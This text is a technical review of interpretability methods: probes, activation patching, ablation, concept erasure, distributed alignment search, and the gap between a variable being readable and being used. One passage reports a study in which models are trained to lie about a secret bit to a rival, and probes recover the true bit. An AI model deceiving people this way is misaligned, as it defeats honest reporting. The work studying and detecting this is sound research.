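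- attention heads that carry both features treat each one slightly differently when the other is present;
- the model computes many combinations early in case later layers need them;
- many useful features correlate weakly with "a and b", and a probe adds them up.

*Compressed Computation* gives another explanation. Its network learned to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, and a probe could read XOR from the same hidden units by using different output weights. In this account, a model that has to compute any one logical combination of two features gets the others with almost no extra computation.

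The finding may also be less general than it first seemed. In an attempt to repeat it on another model with product reviews, probes recovered the single features with over 90% accuracy but the XOR with at most 75%. When the four combinations are equally common, a linear rule can reach 75% even if the state does not represent the XOR, so a score of 75% is not evidence that it does.

By Forster's theorem, linear probes can read every possible XOR of n independent bits only if the state has at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's state has 5,120 dimensions, enough for about 24 features, so it cannot make the XORs of all its features readable by linear probes.

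A readable XOR can cause a probe to fail on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on examples in which b is always 0. In those examples a XOR b equals a, so the probe cannot tell them apart. Code each feature as +1 or −1, and let the state contain a with strength s along one direction and the XOR with strength t along another. A probe with the smallest possible weights uses the two directions in proportion to s and t. When b becomes 1, the XOR changes sign, and the probe's score is proportional to

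(s² − t²)a

The probe is useless on the new data if s equals t, but it still gives the right answer if s is larger. In LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR did appear along weaker directions than the single features, and a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements also worked on "Bob:" statements.

### How unregularized probes pick unused directions

Weak directions cause a different problem when a probe has no penalty on its weights. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compared two kinds of linear regression. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a constant set by the researcher.

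The difference is easiest to see along principal directions. These are perpendicular directions in activation space, chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. The squared error then separates into one problem per direction. If z is the centred coordinate of an activation along a direction and f is the centred target, the weight w minimises, over n examples,

Σ(wz − f)² + λw²

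Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of z and f in the sample, and σ² is the variance of z.

Now take a direction that has nothing to do with the target. Its covariance in a finite sample will not be exactly zero. It will typically be about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. With ordinary least squares, λ is zero, so the typical weight from noise alone is

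σ_f / (σ√n)

This weight grows as the variation along the direction shrinks. The table shows the weight for n = 8,000 and a target with a standard deviation of 1. For comparison, it also includes a direction with a real covariance of 0.5, as well as the weights under ridge regression with λ = 10,000.

| Direction | Standard deviation | Covariance | Weight, least squares | Weight, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
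| Related to the target | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Unrelated, strong | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Unrelated, weak | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the probe gives the weak, unrelated direction twice the weight of the one that matters. This barely affects the predictions, since a weight of 1.1 on a coordinate that varies by 0.01 moves the output by only about 0.011. But it changes the probe's direction, so intervening along that direction may do nothing.

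Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for birth year in the language model Llama-2-7B, using the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The probes read the layer 8 activation at the last token of each name, which has 4,096 dimensions. The researchers then replaced one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match the second person's. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the new prediction and the second person's decade.

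They also used a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The target was the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Because the correct output for any such set of probabilities is known exactly, the intervention loss can compare it with the network's output. In both cases they compared the probes with distributed alignment search, which trains one or more directions on the results of interventions.

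| Method | Llama-2-7B: probe error | Llama-2-7B: intervention loss | Small transformer: probe error | Small transformer: intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.000095 | 0.21 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Causally trained | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The least-squares probe had the lowest error and the worst intervention loss in both models. In Llama-2-7B, its loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe's direction was 26° from the causally trained one, while the least-squares direction was 85° away.

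Testing on held-out data revealed the problem in Llama-2-7B, where the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on new data while the ridge error hardly changed. It did not reveal the problem in the small transformer, where the least-squares probe was still about ten times more accurate than ridge on new data but had no causal effect. Sampling noise cannot explain the transformer result, because the main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Over 90% of the probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error.

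Swapping coordinates along a direction with little variance also changes the activation only slightly. In Llama-2-7B, a swap along the least-squares direction changes the activation about one-thirteenth as much as a swap along the ridge direction. A much larger push might have changed the output, but it would have taken the activation outside its normal range. The researchers searched for a causally effective combination among the 100 principal directions with the largest least-squares weights and found none.

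The recommended method is to try a range of penalties and choose the one with the lowest intervention loss. This selects the probe partly for its causal effect, so its success under intervention is an independent test only if researchers use separate data to choose the penalty and to test the probe. The evidence comes from only one large model, and the theory covers regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes are classifiers. Even so, when a variable seems decodable but has no apparent causal effect, researchers should probe it again with a penalty before looking for a hidden circuit to explain the gap.

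### Predicting activations from variables

An encoding probe predicts the activation from a set of variables, whereas an ordinary probe predicts a variable from the activation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) fit an encoding probe with many variables, remove one group at a time, and measure how much less of the activation's variance the probe explains. This puts the contributions of different variables on a common scale. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but those accuracies do not show which contributes more to the activation. Using the encoding probe, they found that speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity.

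After the model was trained further to recognise speakers, a probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers with accuracy well above the baseline. But removing speech sounds from the encoding probe hardly increased the unexplained variance, while removing the speaker left almost all of the variance unexplained.

The reverse regression can also separate correlated variables. Cagnetta and Acevedo generated each sentence of their artificial language from a tree in which each hidden symbol produces a pair of symbols below it, down to the words. Suppose an activation encodes only one word. The hidden symbol above that word correlates with it, so an ordinary probe will partly recover the hidden symbol. In their network, such probes recovered 11 to 23% of a hidden symbol's variance wherever its children were encoded. When only the word is encoded, regressing the activation on all 63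 symbols in the tree together gives the hidden symbol a weight of zero, because the word already accounts for the activation.

For a multi-step computation, the researcher can regress the activation on the inputs, the candidate intermediate variable and the answer together. If the intermediate variable explains part of the activation that the others do not, the network probably encodes it separately. A function such as XOR has to be included as its own variable, or its contribution will end up in the unexplained part.

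A variable can be easy to read and important even if it contributes little to the activation. In one layer of the artificial-language model, a probe could recover a hidden symbol almost perfectly even though the symbol explained no more than about 10% of the activation's variance. A large contribution does not imply use either. In the Llama-2-7B experiment, the ridge probe put little weight on the strongest principal direction, although that direction had about 6,700 times the variance of the probe's own. Like an ordinary probe, an encoding probe measures association and cannot establish causation.

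### What to report

A probe result is easier to compare with an intervention if the researcher reports:

- the layer and token position, whether the activation comes from before or after any rescaling step, and how many sites they tried;
- the exact target, how common each of its values is, and which other variables determine it in the dataset;
- the number of training examples, the number of distinct inputs and the dimension of the activation;
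- how they split the data, and which items never appear on both sides;
- the class of probe, the penalty on its weights and how they chose it;
- the test score with its uncertainty, next to the score for always guessing the most common value;
- scores with shuffled labels and, if items recur, on a control task that matches the likely shortcut;
- the score of the best input-only model, and of several untrained copies of the network;
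- the score of at least one nonlinear probe of stated size;
- the variance of the activations along the probe's direction, if they plan to intervene there.

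## Measuring what the model uses

A probe leaves the network unchanged, so only an intervention can show that the model uses a variable. Researchers can test necessity by removing something and checking whether the behaviour breaks, or sufficiency by putting something in and checking whether the behaviour appears. The table lists interventions from coarsest to finest.

| Intervention | Question | What it tests |
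|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Does the model need this component? | Necessity |
| Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run | Does the model need what differs between the two inputs at this place? | Necessity |
| Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run | Is this activation enough to restore the answer? | Sufficiency |
| Blocking one attention edge | Must information move directly from this position to that one? | Necessity |
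| Concept erasure | Does the model need this variable here? | Necessity |
| Interchange intervention | Does this part of the activation carry the variable's value? | Both, on the inputs tested |
| Distributed alignment search | Is there any subspace here that carries the variable's value? | Both, on the inputs tested |

### Scoring an effect

A language model gives every possible next word a score called a logit. The usual measure of an effect is the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of one chosen wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose the difference is +3 on a clean prompt and −1 on a corrupted one, and that copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises it to +2. The patch has recovered

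(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

of the gap between the two runs.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most because components add to logits in a roughly linear way. Probability is not linear in the logits, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is even cruder, since a patch that moves the example's logit difference from −1 to −0.1 recovers 22.5% of the gap without changing the answer.

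A patch that merely breaks the model can also score above zero on the logit difference. If a patch wipes out any preference between the two answers, the difference rises from −1 to 0 and the score is 25%. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the problem, because the wrong answer's logit has fallen but the right answer's logit has not risen.

### Ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation uses its average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input.

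The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Suppose a component outputs about 5 on every input and later layers rely on that constant. Zero ablation breaks the model, even though the component carries no information about the input. Mean ablation avoids this problem but can insert a value the component never produces, such as 0 for a component that outputs +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" equally often. Resampling inserts a value that the component does produce, though perhaps never together with the other activations in that run. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, treats zero ablation as unnatural by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

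### Activation patching in both directions

Patching tests only what differs between two inputs, so the second input determines what the experiment measures. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "The Louvre is in", which finds the parts that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation would instead find the parts that handle language.

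The direction of the patch matters too. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests necessity, and copying a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising) tests sufficiency. Write Y(m, r) for the output when the patched component is in state m and the rest of the network is in state r, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted:

denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

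If the correct answer (Y = 1) requires both the component and the rest of the network to be clean, the denoising effect is 0 and the noising effect is 1. If either is enough, the denoising effect is 1 and the noising effect is 0. A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore conclude, in one of these cases, that the component has no effect.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the gap between the two effects the interaction and measure how much it changes the ranking of attention heads. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings by the two effects had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a second task, the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". When the corrupted prompts replaced all the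 names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

### Blocking one attention edge

To block an edge between two positions, a researcher sets a head's attention score for that pair to minus infinity before the head converts scores into weights, which makes the corresponding weight zero. If the model's answer changes, it depended on information that the head carried directly between those positions.

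Attention weights must sum to one, so blocking an edge increases the others. If the blocked edge had a weight of 0.6, the remaining weights become 2.5 times as large, and this alone could change the output. Blocking an equally strong edge from an irrelevant position is a useful control. Information may also travel through a third position or a later layer, so a null result for one edge does not show that the model doesn't use the information.

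*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a coarser version that makes a head give equal weight to every position it can attend to. The weights then no longer depend on content, but this would not disturb the simplified counting circuit described earlier, whose head already gives all patches equal weight.

Path patching applies the same idea to connections between components. The researcher patches only what one component receives from another. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this can show whether a component affects the output only through a second component or also directly, which ordinary patching cannot do.

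### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure removes one variable from an activation and aims to leave the rest intact. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues used in their 2021 experiments, erases a property and measures how much the model's performance drops.

A common way to erase a property is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear classifier for the property, with weights w, and removes the activation's component along them:

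h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The researcher then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until no linear classifier can predict the property. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, achieves the same result in one step. It makes the smallest change that gives the activations the same average for every value of the property, and no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess.

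Linear erasure cannot test a variable that linear probes cannot decode. In the XOR network from the first section, the average of (a, b) is (½, ½) whether the XOR is 0 or 1. LEACE would therefore change nothing, although patching one bit flips every output. Finding no effect from erasure is informative only if the erasure removed something.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure what an intervention removes and what else it damages. They train separate validation probes on data that the intervention's own probes never see. Completeness is how closely the validation probe's output for the target variable matches the intended result. Selectivity is how little the validation probe's output changes for other variables. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, described earlier, is a different quantity.)

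For a variable with two values, the completeness of a flip is the probability that the validation probe assigns to the new value. Erasure should leave the probe at 50/50, so its completeness is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the probability of either value. If the probe still assigns 0.9 to one value, completeness is 0.2. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero even though it is perfectly selective.

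The experiments used BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "the dog near the trees ___". The target was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject ("dog"), and the other variable was the number of the nearby noun ("trees"). The table shows results for the final layer, with each method at its best strength.

| Method | How it changes the activation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
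|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves it to the other side of the INLP classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases linear information | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases a small subspace chosen to defeat the best linear classifier | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep, which replaces a value, worked much better than INLP, which deletes it, even though both used the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that an erased activation matches no possible input, because every English noun has a grammatical number. If so, part of INLP's low score may come from validation probes that misclassify unfamiliar activations. Gradient-based methods worked best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep worked best in layers 10 to 12.

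### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

In an interchange intervention, a researcher patches only the part of an activation thought to hold one variable, then checks for a specific new output. Suppose a network is computing (3 + 4) × 2, and the researcher copies in the part thought to hold the sum from a run on (1 + 5) × 10. If that part holds the sum, the answer should become 6 × 2 = 12. If the patch copied the finished answer instead, the result will be 60.

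When the variable lies along a single direction v of length one, the patched activation is

h′ = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions that produce the predicted output. When one succeeds, the output reflects the new value instead of the old one, which is evidence of both necessity and sufficiency. Failures are harder to interpret because the variable may be elsewhere, in several places, or spread over more dimensions than the researcher patched.

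Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns where the variable is. Its steps are:

1. Write down a proposed algorithm and use it to calculate the correct output for each swap of a variable's value.
2. Choose a site, and start with a random rotation of its activations and a fixed number of rotated coordinates for the variable.
3. Swap those coordinates between pairs of inputs, run the rest of the network, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the calculated outputs more likely. The network's own weights stay frozen.
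4. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

A variant called Boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates to use. DAS and Boundless DAS both search for a rotation, which is linear. With a flexible enough nonlinear map, the search could match almost any network to any algorithm.

DAS can find effective directions that an unpenalised probe misses, as it did in the birth-year experiment by Emneby and colleagues. However, it can return any direction that produces the right output, including one the model does not normally use.

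### Random controls and dose curves

Any large enough change to a network will alter its output, so researchers should compare an effect with that of random changes of the same kind and size. They can compare a set of heads with many random sets that have the same number of heads in the same layers, and a direction with random directions along which a swap moves the activation equally far. Matching the size matters because a swap along a direction with little variance changes the activation only slightly, as in the birth-year experiment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends patching unrelated states.

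A dose curve shows how the effect grows with the strength of the intervention:

h(α) = h_target + α(h_source − h_target)

The patch has no effect at α = 0 and is complete at α = 1. An effect that rises steadily between 0 and 1 is better evidence of normal use than one that appears only at α = 5, where the activation may be unlike anything the model produces. Canby and colleagues found that selectivity fell once they made interventions strong enough, so a strong intervention may work by damaging other variables.

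### Self-repair makes effects look too small

When a researcher removes a component, later components may make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that work for a figure of about 70% compensation. At that rate, a component that adds 1 to the logit of the right answer would appear to add only 0.3 when ablated.

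*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in a language model with about a billion parameters, using a million tokens of its training data. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was imperfect.

The best-known case is the name task in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues traced in 2022 to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. "Name mover" heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the strongest of them has a denoising effect of +2.575, almost nine times its noising effect of +0.294, so a researcher who only removes this head would underestimate its effect.

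Some backup heads become more important when the name movers are removed, and the noising effect of one rises from +0.05 to +0.31. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Self-repair can also come from heads that aren't backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two heads that normally push against the correct name and do so less when the name movers are removed.

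Compensation makes the effect of ablating a group of heads hard to predict. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Without the circuit, the remaining heads push the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference.

Self-repair biases ablation and noising effects towards zero, so it can make a decodable variable look inert when the model does use it. Before accepting such a result, a researcher should also patch in the other direction and ablate suspected backups together with the component.

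### Dormant pathways make a direction look too important

The opposite error can occur when a researcher patches a learned direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero. Only the third passes x to the output.

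The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the two units that normally contribute nothing to the output. Suppose we patch along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The difference between the two hidden states is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the input, but it left the third unit unchanged and used the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

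An MLP layer's hidden activations can change in many directions without changing its output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) on the name task to find a direction for which name came first. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which contributes little to the known circuit, and in the residual stream after that layer. If the logit difference drops by more than 100%, the model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

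| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

One direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than the whole MLP activation containing it. Removing the part of the direction that should not matter eliminated most of that effect. The paper recommends this removal as a test and describes the residual stream as less prone to such inflated effects.

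Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can fail the test too. For example, they take the third unit of the toy network, remove the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, and patch along what remains. The output moves from 1 to only 1.8.

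The toy network in this example can't show whether the test works. The example does not rescale the remaining part to length one, as patching along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output does reach 5, but the misleading direction v also passes the test, because the output weights of a network with one output are sensitive to only one direction.

Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is to the evidence from GPT-2, where they regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Their own search flipped about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, since three components like this one could together change the answer. The average logit difference on the task was about 3.5, so a drop of 46.7% is not trivial. Still, a researcher who required most answers to flip would not have been misled. Wu and colleagues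 also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training each direction on a single pair of facts without testing it on others.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The dormant pathway is one example of how an intervention can put the network into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this problem divergence in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, and ask how common it is and when it matters.

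Patching often produces activations that diverge from natural ones because it can combine coordinate values that don't naturally occur together. For example, suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the point at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of the point at the top edge gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinates avoid this. Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for Boundless DAS, for adding the average difference between two classes, and for replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In all three cases, the changed activations were further from natural activations than natural activations were from each other in a baseline comparison.

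Divergence is harmless when it does not affect later computation. If a weight matrix W maps the change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh. A patch that changes the size of a coordinate but not its sign is also harmless if later layers use only the sign. However, harm depends on the claim being tested, since a change with no effect on the final answer could still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

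Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues construct a network that takes four numbers and outputs class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. Its natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four of these vectors.

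The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The two units that normally signal class A stay at zero, but the third rises to 0.5, and the network outputs A. A researcher would conclude that the difference vector represents the class, although the output came from a unit that never responds to class A. The average class-A activation, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores zero in this network, so a network can fail to classify even the average activation of a class as belonging to that class.

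Hidden pathways usually make an effect look too large, but divergence can also conceal an effect. In an extended version of the example, the same patch gives the expected answer, A, while a context variable is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the network switches to a third class, C, which natural inputs produce only when the variable exceeds 1. An experiment that tested only values below 0.75 would miss this dormant change.

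Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small penalties reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On synthetic data, divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, accuracy stayed above 99%, and the learned directions worked better on a new set of classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and the paper leaves open how to tell them apart. A small remaining divergence could still activate a hidden pathway.

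### Detecting the right answer from the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to answer that question by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a chosen direction. They set b above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs zero unless an intervention pushes u·x beyond its normal range. They then switched off the planted pathways for each successful intervention. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

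The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after a noun such as "king", and choosing a singular or plural verb. Some pathways used new units or pushed existing neurons outside their natural ranges. The hardest kind spread its signal over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination was unnatural.

Their detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), needs no knowledge of the planted pathways. It records the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, then repeats the intervention with every neuron held within its range. If LD is the logit difference after the intervention and LD_c is the value with neurons held in range, then

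HPC = max(0, sign(LD)(LD − LD_c)) / median natural |LD|

For example, an intervention might produce an effect of +3, which falls to +0.5 when the neurons are held in range. If the typical natural difference is 2.5, HPC is 1. A second version first moves each layer's activation towards nearby natural activations, which can also correct unnatural combinations.

The table gives the range of AUROC scores across models and tasks for separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance.

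| Planted pathway | Distance from natural activations at the patched site | HPC | HPC with natural combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons leave their range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Only the combination is unnatural | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance at the patched site, a natural first check, often did worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success may need a larger change. HPC scores high in the first row partly because it is designed to detect the kind of activity that planted pathways create. The second row is the harder test, and no detector was reliably better than chance on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

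The experiments also showed that DAS tends to find hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, those pathways supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes. In GPT-2 small, DAS changed the answer through such pathways in about 90% of trials, so the high accuracy that Wu and colleagues ask for does not rule out a hidden pathway when it is easier to use than the normal one. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of GPT-2 successes that relied on hidden pathways from nearly all to under 5%, and lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen did not test the penalty on the larger models.

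Planted pathways don't show how often natural ones occur, so Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the unmodified models. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes had an HPC above 1. They then excluded the main directions at the site from the DAS search to see whether it would find another route. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1 when they excluded the strongest principal direction and the one that ordinary DAS had found. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task had an HPC above 1. These are candidates for a hidden pathway, but the result does not confirm one.

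These low rates cover only part of the problem. On planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural. HPC also checks only MLP neurons at the final token position, so it would miss a pathway that works through attention or at another position. If later layers compensate when neurons are held in range, the score can be too high or too low.

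## When a variable can be read but the model does not use it there

A probe can recover a variable from an activation even when changing the variable there does not change the output. This mismatch has at least six possible explanations, and only some of them mean that the model does not use the variable.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental readability: the variable is a by-product of the input, the architecture or another computation | Probe an untrained copy, and patch everything that later components receive from the site | The untrained copy scores nearly as well, and no patch transfers the variable |
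| Information left over from an earlier step | Repeat the intervention in earlier layers | It works early and stops working at a later layer, while the probe score stays high |
| The probe's direction differs from the one the model uses | Search the same site for a direction that works, using a penalised probe or distributed alignment search (DAS) | Another direction at the site transfers the variable |
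| Backup copies | Remove the variable from all suspected copies at once | Removing one copy does nothing, but removing all of them changes the output |
| Use through another route | Intervene on other positions, attention edges, queries or keys | The variable affects the output there |
| An output stage that fails to read it | Ask for the same answer in another format | The answer becomes correct, and now depends on the variable |

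### Applying the tests

Networks retain a lot of information that the current task does not need. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes on models that answer questions about images recovered almost every scene attribute with near-perfect accuracy, including the colour and number of background objects, whether or not the question was about them. If a probe scores the same when the question changes, its score is weak evidence that the model uses the variable to answer.

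Information can also remain readable after the model has used it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They used DAS to find the part of the final token's activation that holds the starting month. Swapping that part just before the layer 18 MLP changed the answer as predicted almost every time, but the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower just after the MLP, which suggests that the model had started to combine the month with the number. Probes at the month's own token could still recover the months, arranged in a circle, across the layers. A researcher who intervened only in late layers might conclude that the model never used the month.

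A probe's direction may also differ from the one the model uses, as it did for Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised birth-year probe. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in networks that solve Sudoku and maze puzzles. Ablating the probes' directions had about as little effect as ablating random ones, while interventions on the whole state had much larger effects. Because the whole state also carries many other variables, only a search such as DAS could show whether the model uses the probed variable along a different direction.

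Sometimes the probe tracks a different variable from the one the researcher intended. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models on a game in which they should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite bit to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials cannot distinguish them. In a Gemma-2-9B model that lied on every rival trial, such a probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. Intervening along the first probe's direction would therefore be a poor test of whether the model uses the true bit.

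The two probes also show why researchers should probe again after an ablation. In the final layer of four trained models, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.59. Removing one direction would leave 65 to 72% of the squared length of the other, so the bit might still be readable. If a new probe trained on the altered activations still recovers the variable, the ablation has not tested whether the model needs that variable.

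A model can spread copies of a variable over many units as well as many directions. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model built from units that compute logical operations, and found that ablating a single unit that distinguished function words from content words barely changed the predictions. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing the feature's direction, which removes the feature from every unit that writes along that direction. Even then, self-repair in later layers can hide part of the effect.

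The result also depends on which output the researcher measures. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped internal states while models were writing out their reasoning. The swaps often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper reports that it set no threshold in advance for a negligible effect, so the result does not prove that the final answer is insensitive to the state. Small samples make this problem worse. If an intervention changes none of 100 answers, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

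### Base-digit extraction

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, provide the clearest example of a variable that is readable at a position but that later positions do not read from it. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number N when it is written in base B. The digit's position is D, counting from zero on the right, and the answer is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For example, 300 = 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 12, so its digits in base 16 are 1, 2 and 12. To find the middle digit (D = 1), the formula divides 300 by 16, rounds 18.75 down to 18, and takes the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 2.

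The formula suggests an algorithm that computes three intermediate variables in order before the answer: B^D, the quotient N / B^D, and the rounded quotient. Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer networks from different random starting points, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks gave the exact answer, on average, for 99.83% of the combinations of number and base that were not in the training data.

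The test prompts list N, then B, then D, then a marker, after which the network outputs the answer as two decimal digits. Attention in these networks reads only from earlier positions, so the position of D can collect information about N and B. The table shows where linear probes recovered each variable best. R² is the share of a variable's variance that the predictions explain on held-out data. The last column gives the score of a linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D.

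| Variable | Best site | Probe R² | Raw-input R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

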